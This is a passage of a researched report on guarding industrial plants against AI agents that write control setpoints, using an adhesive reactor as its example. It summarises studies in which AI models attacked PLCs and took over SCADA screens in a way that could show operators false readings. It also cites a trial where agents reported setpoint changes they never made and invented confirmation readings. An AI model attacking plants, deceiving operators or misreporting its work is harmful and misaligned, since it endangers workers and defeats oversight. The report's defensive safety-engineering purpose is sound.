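| Heated process | Above 130 °C | Forces cooling above 135 °C | 20 of 36 |
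| Heated mixing tank | Level above 85% and temperature above 60 °C | Corrects a high level but leaves the heater as it is | 19 of 34 |
| Four linked tanks | One lower tank above 85%, the other between 45% and 60% | Acts if an upper tank passes 95% | 11 of 33 |

The adhesive reactor has the same kind of gap between 80 and 90 °C. Once the agent can edit the limit and the alarm, nothing acts on a batch at 85 °C.

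More detailed readings also helped the attackers. In a matched comparison on two of the PLCs, the success rate after a relevant write rose from 44% to 64% when the agents could see more process variables and control-loop states. Zhou and colleagues recommend separating access to detailed monitoring data from permission to write. An agent that reads the historian to plan production might therefore be safer without a write tool, and one that writes setpoints may not need every reading in the plant.

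The success rates don't predict how often a company's own agent would cause harm. The researchers told their agents to attack, whereas a planning agent would first have to make a serious mistake or follow planted instructions. The agents also began with network access to a PLC, which the adhesive company's agent lacks. But that agent has a simpler way to cause harm, because its plans already contain a field for the temperature. The experiment had no operators who could intervene, and the simulated plants couldn't show whether equipment would have broken. Developers have since released stronger models, so the success rates are more likely too low than too high for a current attacker.

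### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested a longer sequence, from the edge of a company's network to moving machinery. Its isolated laboratory in Virginia imitated a factory with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Infocom, a Greek technology publication, reports that the results came out on 6 October 2026 and that the consultancy used two advanced models, which it did not name. The testers gave the models the network boundaries and general directions, but no engineering documents.

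The models achieved all eight objectives, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. One model needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control zone and start acting there. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights and moved it. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which a skilled engineer could also have used. However, they completed in one run work that had previously taken several specialists days.

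The SCADA test matters most for layer of protection analysis. A model first edited the wrong version of the operators' display, and nothing changed. It then looked up which sessions were live, found the right version and took over the control room's screens. It also found that one SCADA gateway had authenticated sessions with 14 OT devices, including every PLC it had identified. It could have used that gateway to send commands to the controllers while showing the operators false readings.

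A plant may count the controller limit and the operators' response as two layers of protection, but both can depend on such a gateway. If the adhesive company's operators see 70 °C on the screen while the reactor is at 95 °C, they won't shut off the steam. A separate thermometer with its own display would give them a reading the gateway cannot alter.

Firewalls, network segmentation and endpoint protection slowed the models or blocked particular actions. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found another method. Infocom reports that they were also harder to detect when they used the devices' normal protocols and existing trusted connections, so a plant may have to watch for unusual changes as well as unusual connections.

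People approved every exploit and every action that could have had a physical effect. The tests therefore show that the models could find and prepare these actions, but not what they would have done unsupervised. The remark about false readings described something the model had worked out it could do, and the test didn't deceive a real operator. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, and that nobody has yet replicated the results. Booz Allen also calls the findings preliminary.

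The tests suggest that if an outsider took control of a company's own agent with access to a SCADA gateway, the agent's limited purpose would offer little protection, because a capable model could find the gateway's other connections by itself. They don't show that a purchasing agent would start attacking the plant on its own. Attackers can also cause physical harm without AI. Help Net Security notes that over six months, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and knocked a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days, and nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI.

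### Harm without an attacker

Layer of protection analysis begins with a scenario that someone has already identified. Chambers warns that the method suits complex systems poorly because their parts often fail together. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, can find accidents in which every component works as designed.

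An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, such as an overheated reactor. The analyst then draws who or what controls the process, what commands each controller can give and what feedback it receives. For each command, the analyst considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the agent's command to set the batch temperature, the results might include:

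| How the command could be unsafe | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when the process needs it | The cooling water weakens, but the agent leaves the setpoint at 75 °C |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | The agent misreads an email and raises the setpoint to 85 °C |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The next batch's temperature arrives while the current batch is still in the vessel |
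| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent raises the temperature for a weak batch and leaves it there for a normal one |

Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each of these might happen. For instance, the agent reads temperatures from a copy of the historian, so it might plan from readings that are an hour old. This can happen without an attacker, but the table also shows an attacker's options. Leveson and William Young later adapted the method to security.

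STPA doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur, so it can't show whether two safeguards are enough or the company needs a third. It also depends on an accurate drawing of the controls. Engineers can use STPA to find scenarios and then apply layer of protection analysis to the serious ones.

Some of those scenarios develop slowly. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that AI models of a process can drift over time and that staff may bypass safety processes. At the reactor, scale might build up inside the heating jacket until last year's temperature recommendations no longer suit the equipment. An agent might also schedule a batch while technicians have the safety instrumented system switched off for its yearly test. The system's probability of failing on demand would then be 1 for that batch, instead of 0.01.

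In other scenarios, changes come faster than the process can follow. The recipe allows 65 to 75 °C, so 66 and 74 °C are both valid setpoints. Suppose the agent receives a series of conflicting emails about the strength of a raw material and switches between these setpoints every five minutes. The reactor warms by at most about 1 °C a minute, so the 8-degree rise takes at least about eight minutes and the liquid never reaches the upper setpoint. The control loop keeps switching between heating and cooling, which wears out the valves and makes the batch uneven.

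Even one large setpoint increase can make the temperature overshoot. While the liquid is heating up to the new setpoint, the PID controller's integral term keeps growing. It can hold the steam valve open after the liquid has reached its target, and the hot jacket continues to heat the liquid after the valve closes. Engineers usually limit this build-up, but they tune the controller for the changes that people normally make. The temperature might therefore exceed 75 °C even though the agent never requested more than 74 °C. A limit on the setpoint alone wouldn't prevent this, so the plant also has to restrict how far and how often the agent can change it.

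## Placing limits between the agent and the controller

A limit between the agent and the controller can reduce the harm from a bad temperature request, whether it comes from a mistake, a false email or an intruder. One of the adhesive company's four main options is a write gateway, a program between the agent and the controller that uses fixed rules to accept, limit or reject each requested change.

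| Arrangement | Benefit at the reactor | Delay before a change takes effect | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way data | The agent plans from real temperatures | Hours, until staff act on the new plan | Process data leaks, or staff follow a bad plan |
| Recommendations only | Operators get a suggested temperature with reasons | Minutes to hours | An operator enters a wrong value out of habit |
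| Write gateway | Routine adjustments need no typing | Seconds for the checks, then a deliberately slow change | Wrong values within the limits |
| Bounded automatic control | The agent can adjust the temperature throughout a batch | Seconds | Errors build up before anyone notices, and operators lose practice |

One-way transfer restricts the agent most. A data diode, hardware that enforces a one-way link, could send the reactor's temperatures to the historian copy that the agent reads, and nobody could send a command back through it. However, the company's write path runs through the workflow platform and the vendor's cloud, so a diode beside the historian would leave that path open.

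Some vendors sell products that only make recommendations. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* describes a virtual advisor that searches manuals and system history for operators but leaves the control logic unchanged. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes more graduated limits for an assistant that helps engineers program PLCs. The assistant gives advice, displays code on request, compiles it when the engineer starts the compiler, and installs it on the PLC only after the engineer explicitly confirms. The engineer therefore makes a new decision each time the possible consequences grow.

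Bounded automatic control saves the most work, but a language model may be poorly suited to it. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) had a model choose new targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. When the column started far from its target, the model's accumulated error was about a third of a conventional predictive controller's. When the column was already on target and its feed changed, the model's error was about ten times the controller's. These results come from one simulated column, but they suggest using an agent for occasional replanning, such as warming a weak batch, and leaving steady control to the PLC.

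### What the agencies recommend

The December 2025 guidance from nine agencies has four principles: understand AI, assess whether the OT system needs it, govern and test it, and build in oversight and failsafes. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to consider established technology before AI and to test an AI system outside production first.

The agencies prefer that the plant push out the data the AI needs, or pass it through a broker, so that the AI system has no standing connection into the OT network. Data going to business networks should travel one way through a staging area that the plant audits.

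The agencies advise limiting AI control of equipment where no person is involved, but they do not rule it out. An advisory system's recommendations can go through the plant's existing change process. The agencies urge more caution with systems that act directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice. Plants should set thresholds at which a process returns to ordinary automation or manual control, and their safety procedures should explain how to bypass the AI. Logs should distinguish the AI from people and other machines.

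The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used" for "safety decisions", but they don't define the term. At the reactor, choosing between 70 and 72 °C is a production decision only because both temperatures are safe. Engineers can keep safety decisions away from the agent by setting the limits themselves, so that it chooses only among temperatures they have already judged safe.

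CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), published with four other US departments and agencies, covers OT in general. Under zero trust, a system does not grant access just because a request comes from inside the network, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. The guide warns that plants cannot simply copy the version used in offices. A security check that locks out an operator could cause an accident, so the guide calls for emergency access.

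Several of the guide's recommendations apply directly to the reactor's write path:

- OT systems should mostly push data out and accept few inbound connections.
- Each zone should be able to keep running without outside networks.
- IT and OT should have separate login systems, so that a stolen office account does not work in the plant.
- Vendors should get access only for the maintenance period that needs it.
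- Permission to read or write can apply to individual tags.

With permissions for each tag, the company could let the agent write the temperature setpoint but not the alarm threshold. The gateway has to limit what value the agent writes.

### The write gateway, step by step

The adhesive company could put its gateway on the plant side of the buffer network. The workflow platform would leave temperature requests in a queue in the buffer, and the gateway would collect them every minute, so no office system would connect to the plant. The company would also remove the vendor cloud's standing permission to change setpoints, because a bad value sent that way could bypass the gateway. OT engineers could restore it when the vendor needs to tune the heating.

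Each request contains a target, a tag, a batch number, the time of creation and a digital signature. The gateway then follows these steps:

1. Identity: refuse the request unless the signature matches the agent's own key.
2. Permitted tag: refuse any tag except the reactor's temperature setpoint.
3. Expiry: refuse a request more than 15 minutes old, or one for a batch that is not in the vessel.
4. Plant state: refuse if the reactor is in manual mode, the safety instrumented system is out of service, or an operator has changed the setpoint in the past 30 minutes.
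5. Absolute range: refuse a target below 55 °C or above 80 °C. If the target is within that range but outside the recipe's 65 to 75 °C, wait for an operator's approval.
6. Joint limits: refuse a target that would be unsafe in combination with the reactor's other settings.
7. Rate of change: move the setpoint towards the target by at most 0.2 °C a minute, or 2 °C per 10 minutes. Repeat steps 4 and 6 before each move, and read the value back afterwards.
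8. Fallback state: if a repeated check fails, the controller does not confirm a value, or the agent loses contact, stop following the agent. Leave the setpoint alone if an operator has taken over. Otherwise, return it gradually to the signed recipe's 70 °C. Do the same when the batch ends.
9. Log: record every request, including refusals, with the readings, the result and the reason.

A request for 85 °C fails at step 5. The gateway should refuse it rather than reduce it to 80 °C, because a request that far out of range suggests something is wrong with the agent or its information. Reducing it would still heat the batch to as much as 10 °C above the recipe's usual temperature.

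Suppose the reactor is at 65 °C and the agent requests 78 °C. That target is outside the recipe, so an operator has to approve it. After approval, the setpoint rises by 13 °C at 0.2 °C a minute, which takes 65 minutes. The liquid can warm five times as fast, so it can keep up with the setpoint, which makes overshoot less likely. The rate limit also reduces the effect of the conflicting emails that made the agent alternate between 66 and 74 °C every five minutes, because the setpoint can now move by only 1 °C in that time.

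Operators' own commands don't pass through the gateway, so the rate limit can't delay emergency cooling. The agent must have no access to the gateway's settings. The accident estimate already takes credit for the 80 °C limit, so the company can't count that limit as an extra protection layer.

Much of this resembles the checks that Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey report, recommends for AI-generated setpoints. Some laboratories have built similar limits into existing control software. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), the application that runs a coating machine enforces the limits, and the agent has no safety logic of its own. Nobody has yet tested that safety layer against a deliberate attack.

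### A gateway on a working plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested a comparable gateway on a real air-handling plant in South Korea that dries air for industrial use. Before writing a value, their program checked the tag, the range, whether a person had recently changed anything, the size of the step, the total change over time and the time since the last change. In each of 14 live runs, the agent knew its goal, such as raising the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, but had to learn from refusals which single setpoint it could use.

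The agents brought the plant into the target range in 12 of the 14 runs. The gateway refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen of those named a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a step. No attacker was involved. The agents knew how the plant's equipment fits together and tried other setpoints that could help with the goal.

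The agents' reports were unreliable. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one of these runs, the agent issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it noticed that the setpoint hadn't moved, it blamed the plant. Joo and Kim conclude that the gateway's log, not the agent's account, should be the record of what happened.

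The trial covered only one plant and a few goals, and the refusal rate might have been lower if the agents had known their limits from the start. The trial still shows that a short list of fixed rules can stop unwanted commands without preventing useful work.

### Slow drift

A rate limit alone would not protect the reactor. Starting at 70 °C, an agent could raise the setpoint by 2 °C every 10 minutes without exceeding the limit. After 100 minutes, the setpoint would reach 90 °C, where the safety instrumented system should act. After 200 minutes, it would reach 110 °C. The absolute range stops this rise at 80 °C, after 50 minutes.

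Drift can also happen within the range. If the agent learns from past batches and makes each one half a degree warmer than the last, the usual temperature rises from 70 to 80 °C in 20 batches. A check against the previous batch would measure only a half-degree change each time. The gateway therefore has to compare requests with something the agent cannot change, such as the signed recipe. At the reactor, an operator would then have to approve any request above 75 °C.

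In Rosenthal's simulation, the agent sometimes abandoned the specified target and treated the column's drifted state as the new one. A gate between the agent and the column simulated the next 30 minutes for each proposal and checked the result against nine limits. Every early step of the drift passed all nine. Once the drift had gone far enough, the gate blocked further proposals and kept the last accepted target, which had already drifted from the specification. It also rejected a later attempt by the agent to return to the specification, because the sudden change would have required an impossible negative flow.

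The gate still reduced the accumulated error in the worst runs at one operating point from about 11.5 to 0.8. In a separate test, a one-line change to the agent's instructions worked better, reducing the runs that drifted from six in ten to none. A plant should use both, since the instructions may fail after a model change. The fallback should be a fixed value that the process can reach from anywhere in the permitted range, rather than the last accepted value.

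A safety limit set too close to the normal operating value can block correct actions. The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the normal target was exactly at a safety limit, so a tiny fluctuation counted as a violation. In 221 cases, the gate blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same value. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended before they had properly begun. The reactor's usual temperature of 70 °C is 10 °C below the upper limit, which leaves room for ordinary variation.

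### Two safe values that are unsafe together

Suppose the adhesive company also lets the agent save money by reducing the cooling-water flow to as little as 10%. At full flow, the cooling can barely remove the reaction's heat at 110 °C. To simplify, assume that the reaction produces half as much heat with every 10 °C drop in temperature and that the cooling removes heat in proportion to its flow.

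| Setpoint | Heat from the reaction, as a share of full cooling | Cooling flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 12.5% | 100% | Safe |
| 70 °C | 6.25% | 10% | Safe |
| 80 °C | 12.5% | 10% | The reaction produces more heat than the cooling removes |

A gateway that checks each value separately would permit all three combinations. The company could add a joint limit that requires at least 25% cooling flow whenever the setpoint is above 70 °C. At 80 °C, the cooling could then remove twice the reaction's heat.

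The order of changes matters too. If the flow is at 10%, the gateway has to raise it and confirm the change before raising the temperature to 80 °C. If separate agents control the two values, each can send a reasonable request without information about the other's. The gateway must therefore handle requests one at a time and check each against the reactor's actual settings.

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, used a list of known conflicts for a related problem. Language models proposed combinations of security measures for a network of connected devices, and a fixed program activated only combinations without a listed conflict. In their tests, no conflicting measures ran together. But such a list covers only conflicts that somebody has foreseen. A simulation like Rosenthal's can find others if it matches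 the real plant, so somebody has to update it when the equipment changes.

### A simple controller that can take over

A gateway checks the agent's requests, but the process can still go wrong after a reasonable request. Runtime assurance adds a check on the process itself. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three parts. A high-performance controller runs the process but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor selects which controller runs the process.

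At the reactor, the agent and gateway would form the high-performance controller. The safe controller would be a short PLC program that ignores the agent, closes the steam valve if necessary and returns the liquid to 70 °C. The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough to keep the batch from spoiling. Suppose a batch spoils at 85 °C and the hot jacket can warm the liquid by another 3 °C after the steam valve closes. If the monitor checks once a minute and the liquid can warm by 1 °C between checks, the monitor has to switch at 85 − 3 − 1 = 81 °C.

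If engineers could prove only that the jacket adds no more than 8 °C, the takeover point would fall to 76 °C, and the agent would lose the top of its range. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes the same trade-off for mobile robots. Engineers can give the other controller more freedom when they can better define the conditions from which the safe controller can recover.

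*GURU* (2026) traces this design from Sha's work in 2001 to its later use in flight control and spacecraft. Testing can't cover everything a learned system will encounter, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such runtime checks in addition to testing. A Simplex monitor acts before the safety instrumented system and can let the batch continue.

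The design could also save money. If the safety argument depends only on the monitor and the safe controller, the company could replace the AI model without repeating the whole argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that this is true only under certain conditions, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates them. At the reactor, for example, the company would lose this benefit if engineers based the limits on what the current model usually requests, because a new model might behave differently and nobody would have tested the limits against it.

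The two controllers can also fail together if they share a thermometer or a program. *GURU* notes that shared software faults are the main concern about such failures in nuclear plants, where the established defence is to use different designs. The reactor's monitor should therefore have its own thermometer and share no code with the gateway.

### What human approval can catch

People who approve many requests stop examining them closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests to run a command. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about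 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no real project to protect, and an experienced operator who sees two unusual requests a month may do much better. At the testers' rate, though, approval would stop only about one in seven bad setpoints. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

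Users were more critical of whole plans and rejected 39% of them, which may be partly because people often disagree with a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, the result supports asking for fewer and larger decisions. If the reactor's agent changes plans 12 times a day, operators will see about 360 requests a month if every change needs approval, but might see only a handful if approval is limited to temperatures outside the recipe.

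Approvers also need to know what a request will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. Human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without its effect on the files. For the reactor, "write 78 to the setpoint tag" would be just as uninformative. The gateway could show this instead:

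| What the operator needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| The change | From 65 to 78 °C over 65 minutes, passing the recipe's upper limit after 50 |
| The normal value | 70 °C, with a permitted range of 65 to 75 °C |
| The reason and its source | A supplier's email reports weak raw material; the laboratory has not confirmed it |
| The state of the reactor | 65 °C on two separate thermometers, with cooling water available |
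| What happens without approval | The request expires after 15 minutes and the setpoint stays at 65 °C |

The gateway should take these readings directly from the plant, since the agent's account may be wrong. The third row is the most useful because a false email can produce a request that looks reasonable. An operator who sees that the laboratory has not tested the material can ask for a test before approving the request.

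*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. At the reactor, an engineer could occasionally submit an unjustified request for 79 °C, with the gateway set to discard it even if the operator approves. The same paper recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting anyone approve a request if they benefit from the result. For example, a planner with a late order shouldn't decide whether to run the reactor hotter.

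Even an attentive operator needs time to react. The slow ramp to 78 °C gives the control room more than an hour to reconsider, but someone must be free to watch it. For changes that could cause harm within seconds, the only realistic protection is approval in advance or a fixed automatic limit.

### Whether IEC 62443 already covers the risk

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a company following the ISA/IEC 62443 standards "should have little risk from embedded AI". The standards' zones and conduits allow only the communication that the company has explicitly permitted, so the network will block AI inside a control system from communicating outside its zone unless the company has allowed it.

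For AI built into a control product, this is a good argument. Such a barrier would stop the AI from sending process data to an outside service and stop outsiders from sending it instructions over the network, however clever the model was. The barrier would also have blocked the adhesive company's write path if OT engineering had refused the connection from the vendor's cloud.

But the company permitted that connection so that the vendor could tune the heating, and the permission covers 85 °C as well as 70 °C. *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (Das, 2026) argues that a command sent over an industrial protocol can have a valid signature and the correct form and still be the wrong action, because the protocol authenticates the channel and not the decision to move a particular piece of equipment. The paper is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard, but the reactor's four approved links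 illustrate the same problem.

CISA's zero trust guide calls network segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT, but "not foolproof". It warns that attackers can use a plant's legitimate tools and imitate normal operations. In Joo and Kim's study, the agents had a permitted connection to the air-handling plant, but about two in five of their commands still broke a rule.

The disagreement depends partly on what following the standards means. They require a risk assessment for each conduit. A thorough assessment of the reactor link would consider which temperature values could pass over it, and might well lead the company to install a gateway. A company that only checked whether someone had authorised each connection would approve the same four links again.

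## Dividing responsibility among IT, OT and safety teams

A write gateway enforces whatever limits are in its configuration, so the adhesive company has to decide who may change those limits. It also has to decide who controls the agent's account, the recipe and the vendor's access. Production planning currently runs the agent, IT runs its account, operations runs the reactor's controller, and the safety engineers keep the hazard analysis.

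Suppose production planning moves the agent to a newer model that handles suppliers' emails better. IT sees the same account with the same permissions, and the operators see the same kinds of request. Nobody tells the safety engineers, because the company's formal review of plant changes covers equipment and recipes but not office software. In their analysis, they still use the estimate they made for the old model, one dangerous setpoint a year. Every department has done its job, but nobody has checked whether that estimate is right for the new model.

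Gaps can also start on the factory floor. *We've Seen This Movie* (Brockway, 2026) describes a maintenance team that loads a stamping press's manuals and fault history into a small language model on a device beside the PLC. The press breaks down less often, but the company's security staff don't know the model exists or what it may recommend when the press develops a fault.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners asks plants to involve managers, IT and OT experts, security teams and vendors in governing AI, and to include AI in their existing OT risk processes. Brockway warns that OT teams used to working independently may read the second recommendation as permission to set up a separate AI programme. The company would then have two AI policies, review boards and definitions of acceptable risk.

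### What surveys say about ownership

In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities*, 44% of utilities reported limited or no cooperation between IT and OT, and 43% called siloed ownership a major challenge to adopting AI. Cisco, which sells industrial networks, ran the survey with the agency Sapio Research. Of about 175 respondents, 40% worked in IT and only 2%, about four people, worked in OT. Another 19% worked in operations, production or engineering.

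The 44% may overstate the problem. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), which covers all industries, gives a similar figure, 43%, but this includes respondents who described their cooperation as neutral. With 175 respondents, sampling error alone is about 7 percentage points either way, so utilities may be no worse than other industries. The utilities report gives the 43% for siloed ownership only in its summary, without the survey question.

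In the survey for Fortinet's *2026 State of Operational Technology and Cybersecurity Report* (2026), 60% of respondents placed ultimate responsibility for OT security with the chief information security officer (CISO) or the chief information officer (CIO), down from 69% in 2025. More than 700 people responded, most of them in plant or manufacturing operations. Fortinet, which sells security products, hired an outside company to run the survey.

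| Who has ultimate responsibility | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISO or chief security officer | 52% | 40% |
| CIO | 17% | 20% |
| Chief technology officer | 16% | 11% |
| Chief operating officer | 9% | 6% |
| Other top executive | 1% | 3% |
| Vice president or lower | 5% | 19% |

Fortinet interprets the fall as a sign of maturity, arguing that top executives have reduced the risk enough to delegate it, but the figures don't establish that. The share for vice presidents and below was 42% in 2024, 5% in 2025 and 19% in 2026, and few companies reorganise that often. Differences between each year's respondents could explain much of the movement. In 2026, 81% said they planned to move OT security under the CISO within a year. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% said both that the CISO already had ultimate responsibility and that they planned to move OT security under the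 CISO. They may have been thinking of responsibility in one answer and reporting lines in the other.

CISOs have a smaller role in other surveys. In a 2025 survey of about 180 professionals by the SANS Institute and the security vendor OPSWAT, CISOs led only 27% of budget decisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over Half of Organizations Report Serious OT Security Incidents*. Both results can be right, because a CISO may be accountable for OT security while a plant manager controls the budget. Budgets may also be merging faster than daily work. Help Net Security reports that shared IT and OT budgets rose to 46% in the SANS AI survey. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, however, 74% of respondents had not integrated their IT and OT security operations. They blamed incompatible technology and differing priorities equally often, at 44% each, according to Help Net Security.

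These surveys show that companies divide responsibility for OT security in many ways, and that a job title alone is little indication of who makes a particular decision. None of them asked who owns an AI agent that can affect equipment.

### Four ways to assign ownership

A company could make the security chief or the plant manager responsible overall, set up a joint board, or write central rules and leave individual decisions to each site.

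| Model | Speed | Expertise | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security chief | Fast for accounts and credentials, slow for process changes | Attacks, identities, suppliers | A security measure disrupts a batch |
| Plant manager | Fast on site | The process, equipment and staff | Production targets win, or an outside connection goes unnoticed |
| Joint board | Slow | All of the above | Members talk, and nobody decides |
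| Central rules, site decisions | Fast for cases the rules cover | Security at the centre, process knowledge at the site | Each level assumes that the other has decided |

The best argument for putting the CISO in charge of OT security is consistency. *The 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (Christopher, 2024) reports that 82% of CISO-led OT security programmes followed recognised standards, compared with 42% where no company-wide policy existed. CISO-led programmes also tended to have a shared budget, larger than one site could afford. Organisations that followed standards and used OT-specific threat intelligence were 53% more likely to have documented all their external connections, the record a company needs to trace write paths.

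However, the programmes in the 42% group lacked a company-wide policy as well as a CISO in charge, so the policy may explain more of the gap with the 82% group than the leader does. Many companies would also have to create the CISO post. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of 662 technology leaders, only 49% of organisations had a CISO, although all had annual revenues of at least $1 billion.

A plant manager knows what is in the reactor and what will happen if it stops, and can act without calling head office. Christopher acknowledges the argument that sites may know their own systems better and that CISOs have traditionally had little influence on plant culture. At the adhesive company, the plant manager could have a batch cooled within minutes. But the manager also has orders to deliver, and may not know that the developer of a workflow platform has changed a tool. If the company had five plants,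 it might end up with five different sets of rules for the same agent.

A joint board pools the missing knowledge. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, recommends bringing together representatives from cybersecurity, control engineering, operations and compliance. It warns about AI models that data scientists approve but process engineers never review. Such a board might have noticed the reactor's write path, because its members would have seen all four links together. But if the board meets every four weeks, the average request waits two weeks, which is too long to leave a leaked credential active.

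Brockway prefers central rules with decisions made at each site, and compares this to how multinational companies govern their regions. Head office decides which kinds of AI the company permits, what data they may use, when a person must approve an action, and who is accountable for harm. Regions or divisions set up the inventories and approvals. OT engineers help write the rules, and each plant decides how to meet them on its own equipment. Separating who sets the rules from who applies them keeps IT from changing how a furnace runs.

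Brockway's consultancy, TrustedSec, sells advice on this subject, and the article contains no data on results. The model can also fail at the boundary between the central and site levels. A central rule might require approval for "safety-related" changes, while site staff assume that 78 °C is only a production setting. Even so, the model suits the reactor best, because general rules seldom need to change but decisions about a batch can't wait for head office. A company with a single site can work the same way if its managing director approves the rules and named staff apply them. A joint board is still useful for consultation.

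### Why the decider has to be one person who knows the plant

If the company says that production and safety "share" ownership of the agent but doesn't name who decides, whatever is already happening continues when they disagree. This does little harm if production wants a wider temperature range, because the old range stays in force. But if the agent starts making strange requests at night, it stays connected while each team waits for the other.

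Dean Parsons, an instructor who works with industrial sites, reports in a SANS Institute article (2025) that delays during exercises and real incidents that year often came from uncertainty over who led containment and who could isolate the control systems. The organisations that recovered fastest had settled these questions beforehand. This is one practitioner's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it is easy to see why unclear authority would cause delays. Deloitte recommends naming one accountable owner for each outcome and mapping who can approve an AI system, who can pause it, and who needs to be consulted or informed.

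Giving one person sole authority isn't enough if that person doesn't understand the equipment. Suppose an IT manager with that authority sees signs of an intruder on the SCADA server. Disconnecting the server would be sensible in an office, but in the plant it could remove the operators' display and alarm while a hot batch is in the reactor, just when an intruder might be interfering with the process.

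The SANS 2026 survey suggests that security chiefs can overestimate how well their plants would run without IT. Help Net Security reports that every security chief who answered expected their plants to keep running through a full IT compromise, with 62% expecting to rely temporarily on manual controls. Only 15% of practitioners said that their critical processes could safely run in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. The two groups answered different questions, "temporarily" might mean less than 48 hours, and SANS notes that its sample of leaders was smaller. But the 40% is still worrying, because somebody has to know how long the plant can safely run manually before deciding to cut a connection.

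Few people could know enough about both IT and OT to make every decision. In Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (2026), Samuel Pasquier of Cisco calls it unrealistic to expect individuals to cover both fields. The company can instead split the work into separate decisions and give each to the person who best understands its consequences.

### A responsibility table for the reactor

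In the table below, the accountable owner makes the decision and answers for the result. The owner must ask the people listed as consulted, but only someone with a veto can block the decision. The adhesive company has no CISO, so its IT manager also handles security. Its safety lead is the senior functional safety engineer.

| Decision | Accountable owner | Consulted | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's tasks | Production manager | Planners, IT manager, process engineer | Safety lead, for tasks that can affect equipment |
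| The agent's identity and credentials | IT manager | OT engineering lead | None |
| New models and tools | IT manager | Production manager, safety lead | OT engineering lead, until the agent passes its tests again |
| Tags the agent may write | OT engineering lead | IT manager, process engineer | Safety lead |
| Recipe range, within which the agent needs no approval | Process engineer | Production manager, shift supervisors | Safety lead |
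| Safety limits, alarms and the shutdown temperature | Safety lead | Process engineer, OT engineering lead | Plant manager, but only against a looser limit |
| Changes by the heating vendor | Maintenance manager | IT manager, safety lead | OT engineering lead |
| Emergency stop | Shift supervisor | Nobody | None |
| Cutting off the agent | Shift supervisor | Nobody | None |
| Restart after an emergency stop | Plant manager | Shift supervisor, process engineer, OT engineering lead | Safety lead |
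| Reconnecting the agent | OT engineering lead | Production manager, safety lead | IT manager |
| Acceptance of the remaining risk | Managing director | Plant manager, IT manager, production manager | Safety lead, if the risk exceeds the company's limit |

Anyone near the reactor may press the stop button without permission, because a delayed stop could injure someone, while an unnecessary one might waste a batch. The shift supervisor is responsible for making sure that they know how and won't be blamed for a false alarm. Restarting requires several people's agreement. There is time before a restart to find out what went wrong, so the safety lead can insist on knowing the cause first.

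The supervisor can also cut off the agent without asking, because the gateway then gradually returns the setpoint to the recipe's 70 °C and planners can do the agent's work by hand. For the same reasons, the IT manager may disable the agent's account at any hour. But disconnecting SCADA also affects the operators, so the IT manager would first need the shift supervisor's agreement.

The managing director, rather than the plant manager or production manager, accepts the remaining risk, because both of those managers have output targets. The decision should be in writing and include the estimated accident frequency, so that the managing director can't later claim to have approved only "an AI planning tool".

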